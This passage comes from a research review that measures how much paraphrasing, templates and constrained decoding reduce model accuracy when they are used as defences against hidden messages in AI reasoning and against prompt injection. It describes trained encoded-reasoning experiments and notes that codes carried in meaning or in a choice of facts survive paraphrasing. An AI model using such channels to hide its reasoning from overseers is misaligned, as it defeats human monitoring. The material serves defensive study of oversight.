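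The rates in the table include very slight shifts. For news writing, the models changed the certainty of 44 to 75 per cent of findings, but the range fell to 4 to 16 per cent when Belem and colleagues counted only clear differences. In an early test with a slightly different prompt, the judging model also wrongly reported a shift in 13 of 100 pairs written to express the same certainty. A check that uses a judging model should include such pairs as a control.

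Better instructions help somewhat. When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the degree of certainty, the average share of scientific paraphrases that changed the certainty fell from 50.6 to 40.1 per cent. Upward and downward shifts also became about equally common, so an average of all the shifts would be close to zero and hide the remaining changes. It is therefore important to report the two directions separately.

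The original prompt for scientific findings included an instruction to avoid copying phrases, which makes it harder for the models to keep cautious wording. A paraphraser meant to remove hidden messages needs much the same instruction, so it is likely to have the same problem.

Rates for single sentences may not apply to longer answers. When the models paraphrased or summarised whole abstracts, certainty shifted in 15 to 25 per cent of the claims that the judge could match between the two texts. When they paraphrased or simplified complete X-ray findings, it shifted in only 2 to 5 per cent. Belem and colleagues treat these results as preliminary because they had not validated the matching method against human judgments.

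### What repeated rewriting adds

An answer may be rewritten several times if agents pass it along and each handover includes a paraphraser. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, studied long chains of rewrites, mainly using translation. They took 150 documents from each of three datasets, covering book summaries, film scripts and BBC news. Models translated each document from English into another language and back, for up to 100 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then scored the English versions against the original using FActScore.

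The losses grew with the number of rounds and depended heavily on the translation route. Llama 3.1 8B lost facts much faster when it translated through Thai than through French. In the most complex chain, each round involved five translations, using two models and four intermediate languages. Only 5.4 per cent of the claims still matched the original after ten rounds, or 50 translations, and 4 per cent after 100 rounds.

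The test closest to paraphrasing was much smaller. Mohamed and colleagues had models repeatedly rephrase 30 news articles in English and instructed them to preserve all of the meaning. Llama 3.1 8B kept the most facts, followed by Mistral 7B, while chains that mixed models did worse. The factual scores were still falling at round 100. All of the models were small and dated from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the losses is weak evidence about current systems. Round 1 is the most relevant result for a system that rewrites each answer once.

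They also tested lower temperatures and stricter prompts, but only on translation chains with Llama 3.1 8B. With the temperature close to zero, the factual score dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, while at temperature 1 it kept falling. Prompts that forbade any addition, omission or change of detail also preserved more facts.

Belem and colleagues found that lowering the temperature had the opposite effect on certainty. At temperature zero, shifts in certainty became 9 to 20 per cent more common, mostly because the models raised certainty more often. The two results are compatible, since a model's most likely wording could keep the facts while sounding more confident. Lowering the temperature may also weaken the defence against hidden messages, because a sender can more easily predict the paraphraser's choices.

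Belem and colleagues repeated their paraphrases five times. For scientific findings, most of the shifts in certainty came with the first rewrite, but for X-ray sentences they kept accumulating. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 per cent of the X-ray sentences after one rewrite and 40 per cent after five. In one case, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (collections of fluid around the lungs) became a statement that they "may be present", and later that they "are present". A doctor who read only the last version would think the effusions had been confirmed.

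Laban and colleagues tested newer models on editing, a different task that also requires a model to reproduce a document accurately. They had each model make an edit, such as splitting a ledger into separate files, and then asked it to reverse the edit. A perfect model would restore the original every time. GPT-5.4 scored 94.3 out of 100 after one edit and its reversal, and 71.5 after ten such pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, falling from 96.8 to 80.9.

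Results from one rewrite do not reliably predict results from many. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after the first pair of edits, at 91.5 and 91.1, but 48.3 and 64.1 after ten pairs. Assuming that each pair removes the same proportion of the score can also mislead. That assumption predicts a final score of about 56 for GPT-5.4, which actually scored 71.5. A measurement should use the number of rewrites the real system will perform.

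### Text that another agent has to use

The experiments above measure changes in the text. Research on prompt injection provides evidence on how well an agent can still do its job after paraphrasing. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in documents an agent will read, and one defence is to paraphrase each document before the agent sees it.

Pai tested this with 122 tasks based on excerpts of up to 500 words from company filings, government regulations, medical abstracts, AI research abstracts and reports on software failures. Each excerpt contained a planted instruction. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the agent, the paraphraser and the judge. The agent completed 91.8 per cent of the legitimate tasks without paraphrasing and 82.8 per cent with it, a drop of 9 points. Paraphrasing had almost no effect on the attacks, which succeeded 25.4 per cent of the time without it and 24.6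 per cent with it.

The 9-point drop is a net loss of only 11 tasks. Pai did not keep the result for each task, so a paired comparison is impossible. Treating the two runs as separate samples gives a 95 per cent interval from about 0.7 to 17.3 points, so the true drop could be negligible or almost twice the estimate.

Pai's own system, PARSE, is designed to prevent the loss of facts. For documents that contain many instructions or recommendations, it lists the facts first, tells the paraphraser to keep them all, checks that each one is present, and retries once if any are missing. With PARSE, the agent completed 86.9 per cent of the tasks, recovering 5 of the 11 lost to plain paraphrasing. The fact check may not account for all of the recovery, because PARSE also used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for these rewrites. The other 59 per cent of documents received only a simple paraphrase.

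Preserving facts has a drawback for security. Pai points out that if PARSE mistakes a planted instruction for a fact, it will preserve the instruction. Likewise, if a model encodes a hidden message in its choice of facts or figures, a paraphraser that keeps them all will pass the message on.

Google's results look much better for paraphrasing. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) had two 2024 models summarise 1,000 spam emails using ten prompts, producing 10,000 summaries in total. An automatic judge scored the summaries for quality. When a paraphraser rewrote the emails first, the average score rose from 0.287 to 0.305 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and from 0.297 to 0.316 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each gain is less than a quarter of the scores' standard deviation, and the paper describes the change as minimal.

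The tasks probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. A summary of a spam email rarely depends on an exact figure, but an agent calculating a company's growth needs both years' sales. Shi and colleagues warn that paraphrasing could do significant harm when a text is complicated or detailed, and that their emails may not have tested this. A later section compares the damage across types of document.

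In both studies, the paraphraser rewrote a model's input, not its output. The results therefore apply most directly when one model's answer becomes another agent's input. They are only a rough guide for answers that go to people, where the best test is to have people use both the original and paraphrased versions.

### From altered facts to average cost

A low error rate per fact can still spoil many long answers. Suppose a paraphraser has a 2 per cent chance of altering each fact, independently of the others. The chance that an answer with 20 facts contains at least one error is:

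1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

If a paraphraser had a 2 per cent chance of altering each fact, independently of the others, about 33 per cent of 20-fact answers would contain an error, compared with about 10 per cent of 5-fact answers and about 64 per cent of 50-fact answers. To keep 95 per cent of 20-fact answers free of errors, the paraphraser could alter no more than about one fact in 390.

Real errors may not be independent. A paraphraser that misreads a table could get several figures wrong at once, which would concentrate the errors in fewer answers. At a rate of 2 per cent per fact, a 20-fact answer has 0.4 errors on average. If errors always came in groups of four, only 10 per cent of answers would contain any, compared with 40 per cent if no answer had more than one. Counting the affected answers is therefore better than calculating their number from the rate per fact.

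An altered fact reduces task performance only if the task depends on it. If a reader needs just three of the 20 facts, the chance that at least one of those three is wrong is about 6 per cent. Neither the share of altered facts nor the drop in task performance can be reliably estimated from the other, which is one reason to report both.

Some systems rewrite only the answers that a filter finds suspicious. The unrewritten answers lose nothing, so:

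average cost = share of answers rewritten × cost per rewritten answer

Suppose a model produces 600 answers and the filter selects 200 of them for rewriting. Of those 200, 170 are right before rewriting and 152 are right afterwards. Accuracy falls by 18/200, or 9 points, on the rewritten answers, and by 18/600, or 3 points, over all 600. If rewriting harmed the other 400 answers at the same rate, rewriting everything would lower overall accuracy by 9 points. Rewriting only a third of the answers cuts the overall loss to a third without making each rewrite any less damaging.

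The average performance loss measures the restriction's effect on the whole system. It depends partly on how many harmless answers the filter selects, which matters when drawing a capacity-utility curve. The loss per rewritten answer measures how good the paraphraser is. A paraphraser that rewrites every answer and lowers the score by 5 points has a higher average loss than the one in the example, but a smaller loss per rewritten answer.

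Some users may also lose more performance than others. If the filter tends to select answers full of figures, an accountant could lose nearly the full 9 points while someone asking for travel tips loses nothing. The selected answers may also be harder to paraphrase than a random sample, so the loss per rewritten answer should be measured on them.

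## The cost of paraphrasing a model's reasoning

A paraphrasing error can do more harm in a reasoning trace than in a finished answer, because the model may base later steps on the error. Researchers have tested the effect in three ways.

| Experiment | What happens | What a drop in accuracy could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Trace replacement | The model finishes its trace, a paraphraser rewrites it, and the model answers from the new version | The answer depended on the wording, or the paraphraser damaged the content |
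| Live paraphrasing | A paraphraser rewrites each passage as the model reasons, and the model continues from the new text | The model reasons less well from someone else's words |
| Training on paraphrases | A copy of the model learns to reason from paraphrased traces, then solves problems with no paraphraser present | Reasoning in the paraphrased style works less well or is harder to learn |

Trace replacement and live paraphrasing measure how much task performance drops under restrictions that an overseer could use in practice. Training on paraphrases mainly tests whether a model relies on hidden information in its wording. This is the test that Anthropic has repeated on newer models, so much of the evidence is about hidden reasoning and only indirectly about lost performance.

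### Replacing a finished trace

In an early example, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic paraphrased models' reasoning traces, cut them short or replaced them with filler text, then checked whether the final answers changed. They concluded that the benefit of reasoning did not seem to come from its particular phrasing. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026), Liu, Williams-King and colleagues note that the alterations changed the answer in some cases but not others, and that the 2023 study covered only a few sets of multiple-choice questions.

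Trace replacement can make the loss look too small, because a finished trace usually contains the answer. If a trace ends with "30 minutes" and its paraphrase ends with "half an hour", the model only has to copy the result. Its accuracy won't drop even if the exact wording mattered while it was solving the problem. An evaluator can avoid this by cutting the trace at several points, paraphrasing the part before each cut, and having the model continue separately from the original and the paraphrase. Cutting before paraphrasing also stops the paraphraser from moving information across the cut.

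Liu and colleagues turned trace replacement into a score called paraphrasability. They record the probability that the model gives its original answer, first after its own trace (p_orig) and then after a paraphrase of that trace (p_para):

paraphrasability = (log p_para − log p_orig) / −(log p_para + log p_orig)

A score near 0 means the paraphrase made little difference. The score approaches −1 as the original answer becomes less likely after the paraphrase.

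Paraphrasability can reveal small effects that do not change any answers, but it cannot be converted into percentage points of accuracy. If the probability of the original answer falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the score is −0.33. If it falls from 0.99 to 0.95, the score is −0.67, although the model will still nearly always give the same answer. The score also does not depend on whether the original answer was correct. To measure the loss of accuracy, an evaluator still has to compare results with and without the paraphrase.

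To see whether the score could detect hidden reasoning, Liu and colleagues trained copies of OLMo 3 7B Think, a small open model, to write traces in code. They used 5,000 examples for each of three tasks: rearranging binary digits, calculating dates and finding the largest island in a grid. In these examples, a fixed codebook replaced numbers and key terms. Another small model, Qwen3 4B, had solved 15 to 18 per cent of these problems without a trace and 92.5 to 100 per cent with one. A test of paraphrasing needs tasks like these because a model that can answer without its trace may do just as well when the trace changes.

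GPT-4o mini paraphrased the traces. The score distinguished the coded models from copies trained on ordinary traces, and scores were similar when Gemini 2.0 Flash did the paraphrasing. The difference between the coded models and the copies was clearest early in training and tended to fade later, notably on the island task, so a single test at the end of training could miss a code that earlier tests would have caught. The codes were also cruder than the ones overseers worry about most, because the coded traces no longer read like normal reasoning.

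Liu and colleagues warn that removing or replacing a trace may give some models text that is less like their training data than it is for others, so a poor score may reflect unfamiliar text rather than hidden reasoning. An unusual paraphrase could have the same effect, which is likely to be worse when the paraphraser repeatedly interrupts the model.

### Paraphrasing while the model reasons

In live paraphrasing, the only wording of its own that the model can still see is in the passage it is currently writing.

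Anthropic tried live paraphrasing in exploratory work for its 2025 study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that it seemed to distract the model. Part of the problem came from asking the model to divide its thoughts into blocks, which lowered its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by 7% even without paraphrasing. Anthropic does not specify whether this means 7 percentage points or 7% of the baseline score. Comparing live paraphrasing directly with the freeform baseline would have wrongly included this loss in the paraphraser's effect.

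A run with blocks but no paraphrasing separates the two effects. Suppose a model solves 90 per cent of problems in free form, 83 per cent when it divides its reasoning into blocks, and 80 per cent when a paraphraser also rewrites each block:

total cost = 90 − 80 = 10 points

cost of dividing the reasoning = 90 − 83 = 7 points

cost of rewriting = 83 − 80 = 3 points

An overseer who used this system would lose all 10 points of task performance, but only the last 3 could indicate hidden reasoning. Even those 3 could come from content lost in paraphrasing or from an unfamiliar style.

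Dividing the reasoning into blocks may not have to reduce accuracy. Instead of instructing the model to write in blocks, software could pause it at the paragraph breaks it already produces. A further control would pause the model at the same places but put the original text back unchanged. Accuracy should then match the freeform baseline. If it does not, the fault lies in how the software stops and restarts the model.

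Paraphrasing in shorter passages leaves less of the model's own wording in view, but it requires more calls to the paraphraser and gives the paraphraser less context. Researchers should therefore report the passage length along with the loss in task performance, and ideally test more than one length.

### Training a model on paraphrased traces

For its main experiment, Anthropic avoided interrupting the model and changed its training instead. The experiment had four steps:

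1. Collect 10,000 correct mathematics traces from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. Have Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in its June 2024 version, paraphrase them.
3. Train one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the original traces and another on the paraphrases. The base model is the model before reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards it for correct answers.
4. Test both copies on MATH. Each copy writes its own trace, and no paraphraser is involved.

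Suppose reinforcement learning had taught Claude to store a bit of information in its choice between a bulleted and a numbered list, and to use that bit later. The original traces would show this habit, but a good paraphraser would disrupt it. If the habit helped Claude solve problems, the copy trained on paraphrases should do worse.

Anthropic took several steps to make the comparison fair. It ran the paraphraser at temperature 1 to vary the wording, and gave it rules for standardising the text. It also asked for common formatting, so that the base model would not struggle with an unfamiliar style. Anthropic removed both versions of about a tenth of the traces because the paraphrase was more than 25 per cent longer or shorter than the original.

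The two copies had very similar accuracy on MATH (n = 1,500), and Anthropic concluded that hidden reasoning did not play a significant role in the model's performance on these problems. With a sample of this size, however, the test could easily have missed a loss of one or two percentage points. If both copies had scored around 80 per cent on 1,500 independent answers, the 95 per cent interval for an unpaired comparison would extend about 3 points either side of the measured difference.

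Anthropic also varied the traces and the size of the base model.

| Variation | Result |
|---|---|
| Paraphrasing the trace in separate chunks | Lower accuracy, especially for small models |
| Four weaker base models | Much lower accuracy overall, but little difference between originals and paraphrases |
| Removing 5% of words at random | Slightly lower accuracy |
| Removing 20% of words at random | Much lower accuracy |
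| Training on an empty trace | Poor accuracy |
| Training to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering | Poor accuracy |

The chunked paraphrases used a slightly different prompt and had a less consistent style, which may have made them harder to learn. Some also contained nonsense. Where the original model had decided to think more carefully about a rectangle, one paraphrase read "This doesn't help with X", although X did not refer to anything in the problem. Anthropic had not filtered the chunked paraphrases by length, so their true disadvantage was slightly larger than the results suggest.

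Removing words is a cruder way to disrupt a hidden code. If the original traces had contained a fragile code, removing words should have hurt the copy trained on those traces more than the copy trained on paraphrases. Anthropic found no significant difference, but it tested this on only one of the weaker base models and considers the evidence ambiguous. The large loss at 20 per cent mainly shows that base models have trouble learning from badly damaged text.

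The last two rows are controls. If the copy trained on an empty trace had done well, the model would not have needed its reasoning, and the lack of a loss from paraphrasing would have meant little. The counting test checks whether producing more tokens helps by itself, since they give the model more computation before it answers. Counting did not help much, so the content of the reasoning must have mattered.

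Published examples suggest that the copies can learn a paraphraser's mistakes as well as its style. When paraphrasing, Claude 3.5 Sonnet often changed expressions of doubt to "This is wrong". One copy trained on its paraphrases correctly calculated the sine and cosine of 330 degrees, wrote "This is wrong", and then claimed that the cosine should be negative. Average accuracy may have held up because the model had room to correct such mistakes, which would also make its traces longer. A study of how paraphrasing affects performance should report trace length alongside accuracy.

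### Repeating the experiment on newer models

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | 10,000 | 11,000 | 9,000 |
| Paraphraser | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Test | MATH | AIME 2025 | Internal mathematics benchmark |
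| Accuracy after training on originals and paraphrases | Very close | Very similar | Very similar |

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic revised the prompt because the original paraphraser had repeated large chunks of the text. The new test used AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics contest for high-school students, with 16 attempts at each question. AIME has only 30 questions a year, so even with repeated attempts, the result could depend heavily on which questions it included.

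Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes nearly the same procedure, again with 16 attempts per question at temperature 1. Anthropic retrained the base model on traces from an earlier version of Mythos Preview that had completed most of its reinforcement learning, and expected the final version to give similar results. It concluded that any information lost in Claude Sonnet 4's paraphrases had not contributed meaningfully to performance. Anthropic's *System Card* (May 2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 also has a section on ruling out encoded reasoning.

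Both repetitions used mathematics problems that the model had solved without tools such as a code interpreter, so they provide little evidence about long programming tasks or research, where a trace may contain file names, test results and plans that the model needs much later. Anthropic also cautions that a model without hidden reasoning may still leave important information out of its trace.

None of these results shows that live paraphrasing preserves accuracy. The retrained copies had time to adapt to the new style and always reasoned from their own words. Adding a paraphraser to an existing system could reduce accuracy much more.

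### Why the results are hard to interpret

Anwar and colleagues argue that this experiment cannot reliably detect hidden reasoning, whatever the result. If accuracy falls, the paraphraser may have deleted legitimate steps or produced text that is harder to learn. If accuracy stays the same, the paraphraser may have preserved the hidden information. The base model may also never have learned the code from the original traces, in which case both copies would do equally well without it.

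Anwar and colleagues tested the first step, paraphrasing, on six codes they had taught Qwen3 30B-A3B to use. They trained the model to summarise loan applications and then accept or reject each applicant using only the summary, much as a reasoning model answers from its trace. In the training data, English applicants were always accepted and Welsh applicants always rejected. The financial details alone predicted the right decision only about 70 per cent of the time, so the model needed to signal nationality in the summary to do better, and the codes gave it a way to do so.

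The original Qwen model then paraphrased 1,000 summaries for each code, using a mild prompt adapted from Anthropic's 2025 study and an aggressive one designed to disrupt every kind of code. Without paraphrasing, the decisions were 100 per cent accurate for all six codes.

| What carried the hidden signal | Accuracy after mild paraphrasing (%) | Accuracy after aggressive paraphrasing (%) |
|---|---|---|
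| Upper- or lower-case headings | 100 | 61 |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 96 | 74 |
| The word "employment" or "job" | 84 | 38 |
| Active or passive sentences | 50 | 52 |
| A neutral summary or a sceptical one with invented risk categories | 100 | 95 |
| A favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100 | 100 |

The mild paraphraser fully removed only the code based on active and passive sentences. The aggressive one disrupted all four codes that relied on formatting or wording, but had little effect on the two that relied on meaning, which a faithful paraphrase preserves.

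Aggressive paraphrasing also degraded the content of more summaries, 16 per cent compared with 3 per cent for the mild version, according to a judging model. To measure the effect on decisions, Anwar and colleagues paraphrased 2,000 summaries that contained no code. Accuracy fell from 69 to 67 per cent with the mild prompt and to 66 per cent with the aggressive one. With aggressive paraphrasing, correct rejections fell from 67 to 59 per cent, but a rise in correct acceptances from 71 to 74 per cent partly offset this in the overall figure. Vague wording and missing details had made weak applications look better.

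This experiment shows that paraphrasing can fail, but not how often it would fail on real traces. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that a code a model develops on its own might be less distinct and easier to disrupt. A loan summary also offers more ways to hide a signal in the meaning than a mathematics trace, although the choice of which method to try first could still carry information in a mathematics trace. The mild prompt came from the 2025 study, and Anthropic's later experiments used a revised prompt and a newer paraphraser, which may have removed more of a hidden signal.

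Using a paraphraser from the same family as the model is another possible weakness. In a separate experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher and found that other GPT-4.1 models recovered more of the hidden information than GPT-5 models. They suggest that related models may share tendencies that help them read each other's codes, although stricter safeguards in the newer models could also explain the result. Anthropic used one Claude model to paraphrase another in all three of its experiments, so it would be useful to repeat them with another developer's model as the paraphraser.

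### Making the results more informative

The criticism matters less to someone who only wants to know how much paraphrasing reduces task performance. If a paraphraser deletes a necessary step and the model then fails, the overseer loses a correct answer whether or not the model was hiding anything. Finding no drop in performance is also good news, but the overseer must check separately that the paraphraser removes enough information to be worth using.

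An evaluator can test whether a paraphraser disrupts hidden reasoning by training a model to use a known code. The evaluator confirms that the code helps the model solve problems, then measures how much of that benefit survives paraphrasing. Testing codes in the formatting, wording and meaning shows which kinds the paraphraser can disrupt. If the paraphraser fails to remove even simple codes, finding no performance loss on ordinary traces is weak evidence that they contain no hidden reasoning.

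An estimate of how much the paraphraser removes can also put a rough limit on the role of hidden reasoning. Suppose training on paraphrases lowers accuracy by 1.5 points, and the evaluator is confident that the paraphraser removed at least a fifth of any hidden information. If performance falls in proportion to the information removed, hidden reasoning contributes at most:

1.5 / 0.2 = 7.5 points

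If the model loses 50 points without any reasoning trace and far fewer with a paraphrased one, most of the benefit must come from reasoning that survives paraphrasing. But the proportional assumption is doubtful, because a few crucial bits could matter more than all the rest. The limit also doesn't help against a code carried by the text's meaning, because the paraphraser may remove none of it.

Researchers have proposed training the model under the restriction before measuring its performance, to reduce the effect of unfamiliar text. During training, a paraphraser would rewrite each passage of the model's reasoning, and the model would learn to solve problems from the rewritten text. A second copy could train with its reasoning divided into passages in the same way but not paraphrased. If the first copy still did worse, the divisions could not explain the difference, and unfamiliar wording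 would be a less likely explanation.

Training the model with paraphrasing gives a better estimate of the long-term performance loss, but weaker evidence about the original model. A model that once relied on hidden information might learn to manage without it, or learn a new code that survives the paraphraser. Either could produce good performance after training, so the evaluator would need to test the trained model for hidden information again.

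The training itself can also lower performance. Anwar and colleagues describe a related method called tandem training, which West and colleagues proposed in 2025. During training, a weaker model occasionally writes tokens in place of the stronger one, so the stronger model learns to reason in a way the weaker one can continue. This lowered the stronger model's performance, although it remained more accurate than the weaker model.

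The evaluator should therefore keep the freeform baseline from before the training. Suppose a model scores 90 per cent in free form before training, 86 per cent in free form after training, and 85 per cent with the paraphraser running. Comparing only the last two scores gives a drop of 1 point, but training and paraphrasing together have lowered accuracy by 5 points.

Anwar and colleagues also tried training the paraphraser. They used a model that tracked coin flips using code words, writing "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. They rewarded the paraphraser for making the traces useful to a second model that lacked the code, and penalized it if the original model's answer changed. After training, the second model could use nearly all of the information in the paraphrased traces. The original model performed about as well as before, because the paraphrases made its hidden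 reasoning readable without removing it. However, the researchers knew the code and the correct answers, and tracking coin flips is much simpler than the reasoning an overseer would usually need to check.

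## The cost of templates and fixed formats

Unlike a paraphraser, which works on existing text, a model filling in a template usually knows the rules before it starts, so the format can affect how well it solves the problem as well as how it presents the answer. In published experiments, the effect ranges from gains of more than 10 percentage points to losses of more than 60. It depends largely on the template's length, how much room it leaves for reasoning, how the developer enforces it and the model used.

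### Format instructions and constrained decoding

The simplest way to get a template filled in is a format instruction, which describes the format in the prompt or shows examples of it. The model may still get the format wrong. Constrained decoding prevents most of these errors. Before the model picks each token, software works out which tokens the format allows at that point and blocks the rest. It then scales up the probabilities of the allowed tokens so that they add up to 1:

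p′(t) = p(t) / Z if the format allows token t, and 0 if it does not

Here p(t) is the probability the model gave to the token, and Z is the total probability of all the allowed tokens.

Suppose a template for the cellar problem accepts only digits in the answer field. In that field, the model gives "thirty" a probability of 0.6, "30" 0.3 and "28" 0.1. The software blocks "thirty", so Z is 0.4, and the probabilities of "30" and "28" rise to 0.75 and 0.25. The chance of a right answer falls from 90 to 75 per cent because the model had put most of its probability on a form of the right answer that the template forbids.

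A common measure of this distortion is log₂(1/Z) bits, where Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. The distortion is 1.3 bits in the example, but it would be 0.03 bits if the allowed tokens had held 98 per cent of the probability. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), a study of constrained decoding in tool use, credits Reddy and colleagues with showing that the distortion depends on Z. A format instruction should therefore make constrained decoding less harmful, since a model told to produce JSON will already give more probability to tokens that fit. Lee and colleagues didn't test constrained decoding without format information in the prompt, because it produced incoherent text.

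The software also checks only one token ahead. Suppose the format allows an answer to begin with A or B, and the model would choose A 90 per cent of the time. The only valid ending has a probability of 1 per cent after A and 90 per cent after B. Constrained decoding still begins with A 90 per cent of the time, then forces the unlikely ending. If it chose among complete valid answers in proportion to their original probabilities, it would begin with A 9 per cent of the time. Calculating those proportions exactly is impractical for real answers, so researchers have developed several approximations.

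Whether better decoding is worth the effort depends on how much of the loss comes from the decoder. Researchers can measure this by comparing performance with free-form output, with a format instruction alone, and with the same instruction plus constrained decoding.

instruction cost = freeform score − score with the instruction

decoder cost = score with the instruction − score with the instruction and constrained decoding

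The format cost is the performance lost from changing the prompt plus the performance lost from changing the decoder. Many of the early disagreements about templates came from experiments that changed both at once.

### The first experiments and their critics

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu et al., 2024) compared freeform answers with format instructions, two-stage generation and JSON mode, a provider setting intended to ensure valid JSON. It tested small models of the time, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. On reasoning tasks, stricter formats generally hurt performance more, while two-stage generation did nearly as well as freeform answers. On classification tasks, performance often stayed the same or improved.

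Naming the JSON fields in the prompt sharply lowered some models' scores. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B scored 75.1 per cent in free form, 64.7 when the prompt asked for JSON without naming any fields, and 48.9 when it named them. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored about 89 per cent in all three conditions. Claude 3 Haiku fell the most, from 87.0 per cent without named fields to 23.4 with them. But the study also reports parsing errors in 60 per cent of that model's JSON answers to GSM8K, so much of the drop may reflect unreadable answers.

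GPT-3.5 Turbo's score also dropped sharply in JSON mode on Last Letter, a task in which the model joins the last letters of several names. The score dropped because the model always put the answer field before the reasoning field, so it answered before working through the problem.

Will Kurt of .txt, a company that develops structured generation, objected in *Say What You Mean* that the prompts were not comparable. One JSON-mode prompt told the model to "use the tool" without describing a tool, mentioning JSON or naming the fields. Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts. Constrained decoding raised accuracy slightly on all three: from 77 to 78 per cent on GSM8K, from 73 to 77 on Last Letter, and from 41 to 44 on Shuffled Objects, which involves tracking items as people swap them.

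Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, found a problem with this comparison too. Kurt's unconstrained prompts for GSM8K and Last Letter also asked for JSON, so those two results measure how constrained decoding affects performance but not how the instruction to use JSON affects it.

Castillo wrote a plain-text prompt for the baseline and still found no meaningful loss for Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o mini did about as well with constrained JSON as in free form on GSM8K and Last Letter, but on Shuffled Objects it fell from 95.1 per cent in free form to 89.8 with constrained JSON. When Castillo added three worked examples to both prompts, the scores were 92.7 in free form and 65.9 with constrained JSON, a loss of 27 points. Better prompts had removed much of the original effect, but the examples, which were meant to help, made GPT-4o mini's loss on Shuffled Objects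 about five times as large.

### Ten models and four formats

In April 2026, Lee and colleagues published a larger experiment that separately measured how much format instructions and constrained decoding lowered performance. They gave ten models mathematics, science and logic questions and required answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. Each template had a reasoning field followed by an answer field. The prompts described the format, gave two examples of it, or did both, and the researchers ran each prompt with and without constrained decoding.

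The table shows average costs in percentage points. A negative cost means the model did better with the template.

| Model | Freeform baseline (%) | Cost of the instruction alone | Cost with constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1 | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5 | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | 3.5 | 6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
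| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9 | 5.2 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8 | −2.5 | 15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | −1.2 | −1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | −2.5 | −4.3 (JSON only) |

Of the 144 comparisons on the first six models, which have openly available weights, 72 showed a significant loss and 4 a significant gain. With the fullest prompt, which included both the description and the examples, the instruction lowered scores by an average of 3.9 points, and constrained decoding lowered them by about 1.6 more. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 showed it under the instruction alone. Better decoding could therefore recover only a small part of the average loss.

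Those averages count a right answer as right even if its format is broken, so they understate how useful constrained decoding was. It raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7 to 92.2 per cent, while accuracy fell from 57.3 to 55.7 per cent. If validity and accuracy were unrelated, about 32 per cent of answers would be both valid and right without constrained decoding, and 51 per cent with it. A developer whose software rejects malformed answers would be better off with constrained decoding. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Ray, 2026) recommends reporting the share of valid outputs, the accuracy, and the share of outputs that are valid but wrong.

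Constrained decoding sometimes lowered scores by much more than the average. SmolLM3 3B lost 11.9 points on mathematics when the prompt asked for JSON, and another 10.9 under constrained decoding. GPT-5.4 nano handled JSON well, but its mathematics score fell by 59 points in XML with constrained decoding. It often did no calculation and filled the answer field with a placeholder, such as a statement that it would go on to solve the problem. On an identical XML prompt, the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7 per cent and GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5. Lee and colleagues suspect that the newer model's structured-output training focused on JSON.

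*Inference for Reasoning Models* found the opposite split. Across its three models, the effect of the instruction ranged from a 5.7-point gain to a 3.4-point loss. The decoder lowered scores by 1.2 points for Qwen3 8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. Only Qwen3 8B appears in both studies, and in the other one the decoder lowered its JSON scores by 2 to 7 points, depending on the subject. With so little overlap, the disagreement mostly shows that the split varies too much to assume in advance.

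Some of the gains came from a poor freeform baseline. In free form, OLMo 3.1 32B guessed the answers to 16 per cent of the logic puzzles without reasoning, which the required reasoning field prevented. With those guesses excluded, three of its four gains on the puzzles disappeared. SmolLM3 3B scored below chance on four-option science questions in free form, so restricting it to valid options could raise its score. Other gains seem real. Where GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast did better on logic puzzles with a template, their freeform mistakes were mostly reasoning errors, so the template may have helped them work more methodically.

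The losses may come partly from shorter reasoning. Templates made 71 per cent of answers shorter, and the median change across all pairs was a reduction of 162 tokens. Right answers became wrong least often when the length barely changed, and more than 40 per cent of the time when it shrank or grew the most. This is consistent with templates cutting useful working, but it is weak evidence that shortening caused the errors, because hard problems tend to produce long freeform answers, which have more room to shrink, and their results are also more likely to change on a second attempt.

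### What happens when the template gets longer

Fan's June 2026 study used a much longer template and found much larger losses. It tested only 100 problems, all from the hardest level of MATH. The control was a prose prompt that requested the same content without a format rule. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Model | Free form (%) | Matched prose (%) | Long JSON template (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
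| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
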